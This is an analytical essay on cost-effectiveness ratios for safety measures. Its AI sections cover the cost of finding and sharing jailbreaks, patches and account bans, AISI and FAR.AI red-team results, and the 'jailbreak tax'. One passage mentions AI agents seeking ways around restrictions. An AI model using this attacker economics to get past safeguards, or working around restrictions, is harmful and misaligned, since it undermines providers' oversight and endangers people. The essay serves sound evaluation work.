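Van Ours and Vollaard (2016), in *The engine immobiliser*, used this rule to estimate how many thefts the device prevented. People who choose to buy a security device may park in safer places than those who don't, or own cars that thieves particularly want. A compulsory rule reduces the effect of such differences because it puts the device in every new car. The working paper *The engine immobilizer* compares Dutch thefts from 1995 to 2008 by car model and year of manufacture.

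They estimate that immobilisers reduced car theft by 40%, after accounting for displacement, which here means thieves turning to cars without the device. Suppose thieves steal 500 newer cars and 500 older ones each year. After the newer cars get immobilisers, thieves steal 100 of them and 600 of the older ones. Thefts of newer cars have fallen by 80%, but total thefts have fallen by only 30%, from 1,000 to 700. Comparing the two groups after the change would be even more misleading, because thieves now steal 83% fewer newer cars than older ones, and part of that gap consists of thefts that moved from one group to the other.

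Displacement to older cars should also shrink over time, as owners replace them with cars that have immobilisers. A simple comparison can overstate the effect of a defence that covers only some targets, because thieves can switch to the others. They have fewer alternatives when a rule covers all targets.

Van Ours and Vollaard calculate that preventing one theft takes 34 immobilisers at €50 each, or €1,700. In their 2013 working paper, the figure was about €1,500, which they described as a fraction of what society gains from preventing a theft. They also estimated there that immobilisers reduced theft by 50%, instead of 40%, so the result is somewhat sensitive to the analysis. At either figure, the device would still be worth its price if a theft costs society several thousand euros.

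This calculation doesn't need the thief's costs. A test of what it costs to defeat an immobiliser might even have been misleading. Russell Webster summarises a report on car theft which found that technology for defeating immobilisers had been available for years, yet few car thieves used it. The report gives only possible explanations. One is that thieves would have to pay for the equipment in advance and plan the theft, which could put off opportunists. Another is that fewer people wanted to steal cars. A tester who already owned the equipment would measure neither of these things, and might report that immobilisers were easy to beat.

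The same report shows that motorbike thefts were fairly stable from 1999, while car thefts fell sharply. The difference is probably because a thief can carry a motorbike away without defeating its immobiliser. It supports the view that immobilisers caused much of the fall in car theft, because a general decline in crime should have reduced motorbike thefts too. But some car thieves may have switched to motorbikes, in which case part of the gap between the two trends would again be due to displacement.

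A comparable study of AI misuse would count real incidents before and after a safeguard changed, and check whether attackers had moved to other models. The AI research discussed earlier includes no such study. Counting incidents might work for frequent crimes such as phishing, especially if a provider introduced a safeguard for some customers before others. It wouldn't work for the worst cases, because they are too rare. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the baseline chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, or one every 333 years on average, so a safeguard could halve that risk without a visible change in the number of incidents.

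## How long does a measured attack cost stay true?

Two weeks after Twitter's purge, the price of a working fake account had fallen from 40 cents to about 9 cents. The cost of breaking an AI model's safeguards can change just as quickly, because providers repair weaknesses and attackers share what they find. An old estimate can also mislead if it covers only the cost of finding an attack and readers mistake that for the cost of using one.

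### Finding a jailbreak and using it

FAR.AI calls a universal jailbreak "a reusable key" in its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*. Like the burglar's $60 tool, it costs money only once. If finding it costs D, the attacker uses it *n* times, and each query costs *c*, then

cost per use = D ÷ *n* + *c*

Timm and colleagues put D at $102 for chemical misuse of Grok 4.5 by an attacker who screens candidates. A query to Grok cost at most about 9 cents in their tests, by the rough estimate given earlier.

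| Number of uses | Discovery cost per use | Query | Total per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $102.00 | $0.09 | $102.09 |
| 100 | $1.02 | $0.09 | $1.11 |
| 1,000 | $0.10 | $0.09 | $0.19 |
| 100,000 | $0.001 | $0.09 | $0.09 |

One attacker might never send 100,000 requests, but 100 people who share a jailbreak would reach that number by sending 1,000 each. At that scale, a safeguard that made the jailbreak ten times as expensive to discover would raise the cost per use by only about a cent.

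Account bans add a cost to each use of a jailbreak, no matter how many people share it. If a new account costs $2 and the provider bans it after 20 harmful requests, each request costs an extra 10 cents. If the ban comes after four requests, the extra cost is 50 cents. Bans also make finding a jailbreak more expensive. At 20 requests per account, a search of 1,000 attempts would use up 50 accounts and add $100. FAR.AI's dollar figures leave out the cost of accounts because they include only the price of the queries.

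A patch limits how many times attackers can use a jailbreak. If 100 people each send ten requests a day and the provider fixes the weakness after a month, the $102 search works out to about a third of a cent for each of 30,000 uses. If the provider fixes it after one day, the search works out to about ten cents for each of 1,000 uses, and someone has to search again. Sharing a jailbreak can work against attackers, since a provider is more likely to notice one that many people use.

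Finding a second jailbreak after a patch may be cheaper than finding the first. Timm and colleagues adapted the ideas behind public jailbreaks instead of copying the prompts, because they expect exact copies to work less well once providers patch the ones that circulate widely. An attacker could do the same after a patch that blocks only specific wording. If the provider fixes the underlying weakness, one patch may stop every variant of the idea, but separate weaknesses might each need their own patch. The overlap between successful jailbreaks therefore matters a lot here, although it made little difference to the cost of finding the first one.

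The cost-exchange ratio, the attacker's spending divided by the defender's, falls the longer a jailbreak keeps working, because the attacker pays to find it once and the defender pays to run the safeguard every day. Suppose the safeguard costs $10 a day and finding the jailbreak costs $102. If we ignore the cost of queries, the ratio is about 1 after ten days and 0.1 after 100. If the provider patches the jailbreak every ten days and each new search costs the attacker another $102, the ratio stays near 1 before counting the cost of the patches, which lowers it.

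Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't ban users. Nobody can patch a jailbreak either once the model is outside the developer's control, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI's Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

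AISI has also measured how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its report compares two leading AI systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get the first system to answer requests about biological misuse, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to get the second to do so.

These two times measure different tasks. On the first system, the expert found and applied a weakness that someone else had already discovered and made public. On the second, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. If that jailbreak became public and the provider didn't fix it, the next person might need only minutes. The second system's safeguards do seem much better, since the public attacks presumably no longer worked. But the 40-fold gap reflects both the strength of the safeguards and what attackers had already published.

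The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the result as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That description is too broad, because the result compares two systems in one domain. AISI says that progress can look rapid or very limited depending on the systems and types of misuse measured, and it found much less improvement outside biology.

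Newer models don't always take longer to break. AISI found that general ability accounts for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. It attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort companies put into them. A more capable successor may therefore be easier to break than the model tested last year.

AISI's later results cover individual models separately, and its list of safeguards research up to 23 November 2026 contains no newer comparison of this kind. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version. AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

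The security vendor Penligent describes a similar pattern for GPT-5.6, citing OpenAI's documentation. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Fixing a known jailbreak stops attackers from using it but doesn't show that the next one will take longer to find.

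FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and its lower limit on the cost of an attack on GPT-5.6 Sol was $14,200. Six hours of an expert's time at $200 an hour would cost $1,200. The two organisations may have tested different versions of the safeguards, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Still, tests that leave out adaptive attacks can overstate the cost of an attack.

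### Two versions of Grok

FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June 2026 and Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July. Using candidates that an experienced tester chose, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they found a similar or greater number in Grok 4.5. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 overall.

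An attack cost estimated for Grok 4.3 would therefore have been too low for Grok 4.5 in biology, and might have been too high in other areas. The report gives only the number of jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, not their cost, so we can't tell how much the cost changed. The drop in biology jailbreaks may also overstate the improvement, since a single fix could have removed all ten if they relied on the same weakness.

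The team let Grok 4.5 write longer replies than Grok 4.3. But the shorter limit may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of replies, so the limit probably doesn't explain the difference.

### Better tools for the attacker

Attack costs can also fall when the defence stays the same. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AI models tried to take over part of a simulated company network. AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

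| Attacking model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it could have reported only a lower limit on the attack's cost. Testing the next model gave an actual cost, and the cost with its successor was 61% lower. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50.

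These figures are a poor guide to the cost of attacking a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no staff to respond to an intrusion. A configuration error also gave the attacker an easier starting point than AISI intended. These problems probably affect the comparison between the models less. After the results came out, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

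Attackers may eventually not need to break a particular model's safeguards. In December 2025 AISI estimated, based on outside data, that the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed models in ability. If that gap applies to a dangerous skill, an attacker who can't afford to jailbreak today's best closed model could wait less than a year for an open-weight model with the same skill. AISI argues that strong safeguards are still useful because the delay gives society time to prepare.

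### The jailbreak tax

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much less accurate a model's answers become after a jailbreak. Whether bomb-making instructions would work is hard to check, so they trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems. They then used eight jailbreaks to get around the refusals and counted the correct answers. Accuracy fell by up to 92%.

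Sharing a jailbreak spreads the work of discovering it over many people, but the model is still less accurate every time one of them uses it. If accuracy falls by 92%, an attacker needs 12.5 times as many queries for each correct answer. The problem is worse for an attacker who can't tell which answers are correct, because asking again doesn't help.

Jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less in stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason. An attacker would therefore need about 49% more queries per correct answer with Haiku and about 8% more with Opus.

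Opus 4.6 with a jailbreak scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 without one on all five sets of questions. So even though the jailbreak makes the stronger model's answers worse, an attacker still gets better answers from it than from the weaker model.

The average also overstates the tax for an attacker who can choose which jailbreak to use. Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so their effect on accuracy hardly matters. The one that got past them most reliably reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%.

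But the tax hasn't disappeared, although Timm and colleagues cite this study as evidence that it has. Across all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 as an agent, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%. Small losses can also compound. If a project has ten independent steps and the chance of success at each falls by 7.7%, the chance of completing it falls by 55%.

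The 92% and the 7.7% shouldn't be read as a trend, because the first is the worst result from one study and the second is an average from another. The evidence that the tax shrinks comes from Zhu and colleagues' comparison of weaker and stronger models, all made by Anthropic, where the researchers work. AISI's experience is consistent with this, since its universal jailbreaks elicited answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on the tax when they argue that a model is safe. A developer who had counted a 33% loss as part of the attacker's cost would overstate that cost for a stronger model.

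### When to test again

An estimate can show what an attack cost against one version of a model, given the safeguards and attack methods at the time. How long it stays true depends on whether the attack succeeded. If a tester found a jailbreak for $102, an attacker with the same tools should be able to do the same for about that much as long as the model, its safeguards and its prices don't change. Better tools could make the attack cheaper, but they wouldn't make the old method more expensive. A lower limit from a failed search is less durable, because it becomes false as soon as someone finds a method that works for less.

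Several events would call for a new test:

| Event | Likely effect on the attacker's cost |
|---|---|
| The provider releases a new version | Rises in some domains and may fall in others |
| The provider patches a jailbreak | Rises for anyone who relied on it |
| Someone publishes a working jailbreak | Discovery becomes almost free until the provider fixes it |
| A better attack method or model appears | Falls, even if the safeguards stay the same |
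| The provider changes its prices or how quickly it bans accounts | Changes the cost of every use |

FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major release. These updates could miss other changes in attack cost, because a provider can change its safeguards without announcing it and an attacker can keep a new method secret. Evaluators therefore also need to run some tests on a fixed schedule.

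Evaluators don't have to repeat the whole search each time they recheck an attack's cost. At 9 cents a query, trying one known jailbreak on all 72 requests in a domain costs about $6.50. If it still works, finding a jailbreak probably costs no more than before, and may cost less. If it fails, they have to search again, because a patch may have blocked that jailbreak but left others working.

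## How is a safety measure judged when no attacker pays?

The defences described so far were aimed at people who might give up if an attack became too expensive. A wiring fault or a software bug has no budget, so a safety measure can't impose a cost on it, and the numerator of the cost-exchange ratio has no literal meaning. An AI agent that looks for ways around a restriction to finish its task is a partial exception, because its operator can limit how much computing it uses. But the agent isn't spending its own money, so a higher price wouldn't necessarily make it stop.

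For accidents, analysts divide the cost of a measure by the harm it prevents. If a town spends $300,000 on smoke alarms and they prevent three deaths, each death prevented costs $100,000. A lower number is better, because the defender's cost is now on top. Unlike the cost-exchange ratio, this ratio includes the measure's effect. The town can look up what it spent, but it has to estimate how many deaths the alarms prevented.

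### The incremental ratio and net benefit

Suppose a company's AI agent accidentally destroys customers' files 100 times a year, and each loss costs $5,000 to fix. The company can either make the agent ask for confirmation before it deletes anything or keep a full backup.

| Measure | Cost per year | Losses prevented | Cost per loss prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | $20,000 | 40 | $500 | $180,000 |
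| Full backup | $140,000 | 90 | $1,556 | $310,000 |

Net benefit is the value of the effect minus the cost. For the backup, that is 90 × $5,000 − $140,000, or $310,000. Confirmation costs about a third as much per loss prevented, but the backup's net benefit is $130,000 higher.

The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio shows why. It divides the difference in cost between two options by the difference in their effects:

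incremental ratio = (cost of B − cost of A) ÷ (effect of B − effect of A)

The backup prevents 50 more losses than confirmation does, at an extra cost of ($140,000 − $20,000) ÷ (90 − 40), or $2,400, per loss. That is worth paying to avoid a $5,000 loss. If each loss cost only $2,000, confirmation would be the better choice, with a net benefit of $60,000 against the backup's $40,000. The backup's average cost of $1,556 per loss prevented would still be below $2,000, but the 50 additional losses would cost more to prevent than to put right.

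To calculate a net benefit, an analyst must put a value on each unit of harm. This is easy for a lost file, but valuing a human life is controversial, so many health and safety studies report only the cost per life saved or per year of life saved.

### Five hundred ways to save a life

The best-known collection of these ratios is *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs and colleagues, 1995). It gathers published estimates for 587 measures in the United States, adjusted where possible to a common definition, the net cost per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing fatal injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

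At those medians, the money that saves one year of life through toxin control would save about 147 years through medicine. John Graham of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder". In a follow-up study of 185 measures, he and Tammy Tengs, his colleague there, estimated that moving money to the most cost-effective ones could save 60,200 more lives a year at no extra cost.

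The law professor Lisa Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, objected that much of this money was never spent. Nine of the ten most expensive measures in the first study were toxin controls, and no regulator had put any of them into effect. The most expensive, a control on chloroform from paper mills that would have cost $99 billion per year of life saved, had never been proposed.

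The follow-up study included 90 environmental measures, of which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had implemented only 11. Tengs said the study treated only 20 of its 185 measures as not implemented at all, so it must have treated at least 59 measures that no agency required as partly or fully implemented. She explained that experts she and Graham had consulted said measures the EPA never adopted might still have been implemented to some degree. Heinzerling doubts that firms would volunteer for controls that cost millions of dollars per year of life saved. Rejecting a $1 billion rule also doesn't give anyone $1 billion to spend on vaccinations.

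In her *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (2002), Heinzerling accepts that a study may include measures nobody has adopted. The cost estimates for those measures could be accurate. But a table that includes them shows what analysts have studied rather than what the country spends, and some of its worst entries may be measures that regulators sensibly rejected.

Some measures also appeared more than once. One estimate for controlling arsenic from glass plants was $2.3 million per year of life and another was $51 million. Two estimates for banning a type of foam insulation were $11,000 and $220,000. Since estimates for the same measure can differ twentyfold, a twentyfold gap between two different measures may be due more to how analysts made the estimates than to the measures themselves.

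### What counts as a life saved

Tengs and Graham counted only deaths prevented. Controls on toxic chemicals can also protect wildlife and prevent nonfatal illnesses, so the ratio divides the controls' whole cost by only part of their benefit. According to Heinzerling, Tengs replied that medical and safety measures have uncounted benefits too. That is true, but measures such as helmet laws don't protect the environment.

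The studies also discounted the future, giving less weight to later benefits. At their rate of 5% a year, saving a 35-year-old who then lives to 77 counts as about 17 years of life instead of 42. Discounting makes toxin controls look particularly expensive, because they often prevent cancers that would appear decades later.

Discounting future lives saved can greatly raise a regulation's estimated cost per life. In 1986 John Morrall, an economist at the White House's Office of Management and Budget, listed the cost per life saved for 44 federal regulations. According to Heinzerling's *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions* (1998), he estimated that a limit on arsenic in workplaces would save 11.7 lives a year, but discounting at 10% reduced this to about 0.35, which raised the cost per life 33-fold. Using the agencies' own risk estimates without discounting, Heinzerling finds that all but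 two of the regulations cost less than $5 million per life saved.

The argument for discounting is that without it, a government should never spend money to save lives now, because it could always invest the money and save more people later. Heinzerling replies that saving a life may also become more expensive, and that stopping pollution today is the only way to prevent some future deaths. The choice between her figures and Morrall's depends partly on how much future lives should count, so she doesn't claim that hers are simply right and Morrall's wrong.

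*Saving Lives* (Morrall, 2003) argued that most of the specific criticism of Morrall's table rested on misrepresentations and mistakes. It extended the table to 76 regulations and again found wide differences, with rules on safety and heart disease more cost-effective than rules on cancer. Discounting probably doesn't explain all of the differences, but anyone comparing a cancer rule with a seat-belt rule still needs to know the discount rate.

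Heinzerling's most straightforward complaint is that politicians and scholars cited the 60,200 figure as the number of lives lost to bad regulation. In the study's results, more than half of the potential gain came from medicine, where a typical change would be for more doctors to advise patients to stop smoking. Moving money within the EPA accounted for less than 2% of the gain, or fewer than about 1,200 lives.

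### When nobody knows the probability

All these studies needed an estimate of how often the harm would occur. Break-even analysis leaves that number open and asks how high it would have to be for the measure to pay for itself. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, used it for measures against hijackers who want to crash an airliner into a building. Hijackers are attackers, but the method ignores what they pay and treats an attack as an event with a certain probability, like an engine failure:

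net benefit = *p* × *L* × ΔR − *C*

Here *p* is the number of attacks expected per year, *L* is the loss from a successful one, ΔR is the reduction in the chance of success, and *C* is the yearly cost of the measure. Setting the net benefit to zero gives the break-even rate:

*p* = *C* ÷ (*L* × ΔR)

The researchers put the loss at $50 billion, within a range of $10 billion to $100 billion. To estimate ΔR, they assumed a success rate for every existing layer of security. Eleven checks before boarding would each stop 10% of hijackers, a locked cockpit door would stop 75% of those who reached it, and so on. Multiplying the chances of getting past each layer gave a 93% chance that a hijacking would fail. They then added each of three further measures separately:

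| Added measure | Cost per year | Rise in the chance of stopping a hijacking | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding barrier in front of the cockpit door | $13.5 million | 5 points | One attack in about 200 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2 points | One attack in about 45 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1 point | 2.4 attacks a year |

The barrier is easy to justify because even a very pessimistic critic of airport security would struggle to argue that hijackings happen less than once every 200 years. The air marshals are much harder to justify. Their cost includes about $250 million a year in seats that airlines can't sell, which wouldn't appear in the marshals' own budget.

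Stewart and Mueller describe these as "otherwise successful" attacks, but their arithmetic requires the rate to include every attempt that would succeed if there were no security at all, and 93% of those would fail even without the added measure. If we count only hijackings that would get past all other security, air marshals stop about 10% of them and break even at a rate of 24% a year, or roughly one every four years. Someone who compared the published 2.4 with the number of successful hijackings would therefore overstate the break-even rate by a factor of ten.

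Air marshals probably fall short of the lower threshold too. A later paper, *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (Stewart and Mueller, 2018), reports no successful terrorist attack on a US airliner since 2001. By the rule of three, used earlier for jailbreak searches that found nothing, almost 17 years without an attack suggests a rate below about 18% a year, or 20% if there had been no marshals. Both are below the break-even rate of 24%. But if a successful hijacking would cost $100 billion, the break-even rate falls to 12%, and the record is too short to show whether marshals meet it.

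The incremental ratio strengthens the case against the full air marshal budget. The 2013 paper considers a package with barriers on every aircraft, double the funding for armed pilots and 75% less for marshals. Restoring the marshals' full budget would cost $900 million a year and raise the chance of stopping a hijacking by only 0.1 percentage points. If a successful hijacking caused a $50 billion loss, there would have to be 18 attempts a year to justify the extra spending.

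The break-even rate also depends on how sure the decision-maker wants to be. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners*, Stewart and Mueller (2011) found that body scanners at US airports would pay for themselves on average if there were more than one attack every two years. For a decision-maker to be 90% certain that the scanners were worth the money, there would have to be 1.6 to 3.3 attacks a year.

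The weakest numbers are the estimates of how well each layer works. Stewart and Mueller had little data for their 2018 paper, so they turned verbal judgements into percentages, such as 15% for "highly improbable" and 75% for "probable". With these estimates, the layers together stopped 93.1% of bombings. Stewart and Mueller call this result robust because even large changes to the inputs mostly moved it by no more than four percentage points.

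But expected harm depends on how many attacks succeed. In the main estimate, 6.9% of attempts succeed. That falls to 2.7% if every layer works 50% better, and rises to 14.4% if every check before boarding works half as well. Expected harm therefore varies about fivefold, although the share of attacks stopped only ranges from 85.6% to 97.3%.

### AI failures without an attacker

A burglar may try the kitchen window when someone improves the front door, but a software bug doesn't adapt to a safety measure. People may still respond to the measure by taking less care. Stewart and Mueller suggest that passengers might hesitate to confront a hijacker if they thought an air marshal was on board. Similarly, an employee who knows that software checks an AI system's work might check it less carefully.

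*Underwriting the Agent Economy* deals with the practical problem of pricing such failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, calculates expected loss as

severity × probability × usage

Insurers can often estimate the severity of an accident from similar incidents that didn't involve AI, and ideally they could get usage data from the provider's records. The probability of an accident is harder to estimate because insurers need to know how often the system fails in ordinary use. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, shows how badly it fails under pressure, so neither its results nor the price of a jailbreak helps much. Incident data are scarce, and tables based on past losses go out of date quickly because the systems keep changing.

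*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimates, as an illustration, that an AI platform with 1,000 daily users and 3.65 million queries a year (about ten per user per day) has an expected liability of roughly $10,000 a year. The paper recommends using such estimates to compare orders of magnitude and doesn't claim that they capture every kind of harm.

Even an estimate that is right to within a factor of ten can leave the decision open. Suppose a safeguard costs a tenth of a cent per query, or $3,650 a year, and would halve the platform's liability. The provider can check the cost on its bill, but not the benefit:

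| True liability without the safeguard | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a year | $500 | −$3,150 |
| $10,000 a year | $5,000 | $1,350 |
| $100,000 a year | $50,000 | $46,350 |

Halving the liability is an assumption, and testing it could be very expensive. If the safeguard reduces serious failures from one in 100,000 queries to one in 200,000, a standard test would need about 4.7 million queries with the safeguard and 4.7 million without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Together, that is more than two years of the platform's traffic. A test of 10,000 queries that found no failures would be consistent with up to about 1,100 failures a year.

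Some researchers therefore assume a relationship between spending and safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an economic model of AI providers and the firms that use their systems, assumes that the probability of accidents falls as a power of the number of safety training examples. If the power is 1, using four times as many examples cuts accidents by 75%. If it is 0.5, the reduction is 50%, and if it is 0.1, the reduction is 13%. With accident losses of $1 million a year, the extra examples would save $750,000, $500,000 or $130,000 a year. The model is useful for studying how firms might respond to incentives, but a developer can't use it to find out which power is right.

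Another option is to set a limit on risk and find the cheapest way to stay below it, as Hitch and McKean might have advised. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares policies for pacing AI development, which move computing power from customers to safety research. It measures their cost as the value of the services customers lose, and it avoids having to price a catastrophe because it doesn't convert the remaining risk into money. But a policy that must keep risk below the limit even if safety research turns out to be unproductive still has to assume some minimum productivity. The cost falls steeply as that minimum rises, so uncertainty about how much the research reduces risk makes the cost uncertain too.

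Stewart and Mueller could plausibly treat a sniffer dog and a cockpit door as independent layers. But two AI checks built on the same model may miss the same errors, like the two filters in the earlier example that both looked for suspicious wording. If each check misses 10% of errors, the two together could miss from 1%, if their misses are independent, to 10%, if they miss the same errors.

Break-even analysis can still help when the effect is this uncertain. Suppose a bank is considering a $200,000-a-year check on an AI agent that makes payments. A serious failure would cost $100 million, and engineers think the check would catch between 10% and 80% of such failures. At 80%, the check pays for itself if a failure would otherwise happen more than once in 400 years. At 10%, the failure would have to happen more than once in 50 years. If the engineers agree that failures are more common than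 one in 50 years, the bank should buy the check without waiting for a better estimate. If they think the rate is between the two, the bank should first plant faulty payments to measure what share the check catches.

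## What should an evaluation report disclose about such a ratio?

A break-even formula shows every number it depends on, so the bank in the last example could see which one was uncertain. A cost-exchange ratio merges its assumptions into a single figure, so readers can examine them only if the author lists them. Suppose a developer announces, "Our safeguard costs attackers 100 times what it costs us." This could mislead almost every reader even if the arithmetic is correct.

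### How a ratio of 100 becomes 0.4

In this invented example, the safeguard is a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. The developer's testers spent $40,000 on queries and found 20 universal jailbreaks, an average of $2,000 each. With the filter off, they only had to get past the model's own refusals, and a jailbreak cost $400.

The filter uses $20 of computing a day. Staff who review flagged requests and patch jailbreaks cost $1,000 a month. The filter also wrongly refuses 480 requests a month, and each wrong refusal costs users $5. Building the filter cost $240,000, and the developer expects to use it for two years. Because of the patches, an attacker has to search for a new jailbreak every month.

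| Calculation | Attacker's cost | Defender's cost | Ratio (attacker ÷ defender) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As announced | $2,000 | $20 | 100 |
| Subtract the cost of a search with the filter off | $1,600 | $20 | 80 |
| Count a month of computing instead of a day | $1,600 | $600 | 2.7 |
| Add staff and wrong refusals | $1,600 | $4,000 | 0.4 |
| Add a month's share of the building cost | $1,600 | $14,000 | 0.11 |

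The developer got a ratio of 100 by dividing the cost of a search that attackers make once a month by the cost of one day's computing. Readers could have noticed the mismatched periods if the report had included the formula, showing which cost was divided by which and the period each covered. They would also need the $400 baseline and a list of whose costs the developer counted.

The report has to state whether its ratio uses marginal or average costs. A developer deciding whether to keep running the filter needs the ratio based on marginal costs, 0.4, while one deciding whether to build it needs the ratio based on average costs, 0.11.

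The table also counts only one attacker. If 250 attackers each ran a search every month, the filter would add $400,000 to their costs, and dividing that by $4,000 would give 100 again. If one of them posted the jailbreak online, the others wouldn't need to search, and the ratio would fall back to 0.4. A report that adds up costs over many attackers should state how many it assumes and whether they share what they find.

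### The test behind the attacker's cost

The $2,000 is what the developer's own testers spent, using software that most attackers don't have. A report should describe the tools, skill and budget behind any such figure, whether it is a price or a time. A six-hour search takes five times as much labour if a team of five does it instead of one expert.

The report also has to define success. A jailbreak that works on 70% of requests misses the 75% threshold that Timm and colleagues use, although it would still give an attacker about 50 of the 72 answers.

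Dates and version numbers may not be enough to identify what the testers attacked. Timm and colleagues also list each model's reasoning level, which controls how much the model deliberates before it answers. They ran most models at or near the highest level and note that more deliberation generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. An attacker who chose a lower level might therefore pay less than the published price.

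A report should cover uncertainty from both chance and assumptions about the attacker. Timm and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for the number of universal jailbreaks they found by random search. Those intervals imply average costs of roughly $46–74 for Grok 4.5 and $177–439 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But when the team changed only how the imagined attacker screens candidates, Grok's median price ranged from $122 to $925. An interval that reflects only chance would make the price look much more certain than it is. If a search finds nothing, the report should give the number of attempts and the amount spent beside the lower limit on the price.

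Finally, the report should name the attacker's cheapest known alternative. Timm and colleagues warn that people refused by one model could "shop around" for another. Grok was the cheapest of the four models to break, so making Claude Fable 5 ten times as expensive to break raises an attacker's costs only if the attacker needs something that Claude can do and Grok can't.

### "A direct measure of safeguard strength"

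In an appendix, Timm and colleagues call their dollar figure for a universal jailbreak "a direct measure of safeguard strength", reasoning that a better-defended model costs more to break. But in the limitations section, they write that the estimate assumes an attacker with their tools, and that for anyone else it offers "a meaningful relative comparison of difficulty to jailbreak, but not an absolute price".

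The appendix's conclusion doesn't follow from its premise, because things other than better safeguards can also raise the cost of finding a jailbreak. The formula multiplies the number of attempts by the price of an attempt, so if a provider doubled its query prices, the measured "strength" would double with no change to the safeguards. Query prices may already affect the comparison between models. The average cost of finding a jailbreak was 4.8 times as high for Gemini as for Grok, but Grok had only 3.5 times as many jailbreaks. The rest of the gap comes from higher total spending on the search against Gemini, probably because its queries cost more.

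The tables are less accurate than the limitations section. They shade each result by "safeguard strength", with under $500 as weak, $500 to $5,000 as moderate and over $5,000 as strong. Those are absolute price bands, and the label depends on which attacker the team assumes. Grok's chemical safeguards are weak against an attacker who screens candidates ($102) and moderate against one who doesn't ($719). Gemini's cyber safeguards go from moderate ($581) to strong ($6,200). A label such as "estimated query cost of finding one universal jailbreak, using our tools" would describe the number correctly.

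Cantelli-Forti and colleagues set stricter rules for the Deception Exchange Rate, their score for decoys. They write that evaluators must report the conversion factors with every value, and that scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies share weights or publish conversion tables. They also require sensitivity analyses, which show how much the result changes under different assumptions. They describe their worked example as "not a claim of asymmetric cost".

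Even so, the example doesn't meet their own rules. They give the defender's total as about 0.6 without listing the costs that make it up, so a reader can't check the score of 0.5 or see how it would change if staff time counted for more. This omission is minor in an illustration, but it would be serious in a report that someone used to choose a decoy.

### What existing standards cover

Health economists compare treatments by their costs and results. Their reporting standard, *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) Statement* (Husereau, Drummond and colleagues, 2022), lists 28 items that a study should report. One is the study's perspective, which determines whose costs it counts. For example, a hospital saves money by sending patients home a day early, but relatives may lose a day's pay to look after them.

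The nearest equivalent for AI is STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The table matches the disclosures that a cost-exchange ratio needs with the closest items in each standard's checklist:

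| What to disclose about the ratio | CHEERS 2022 | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Formula and direction | Overall summary measure | Scoring method |
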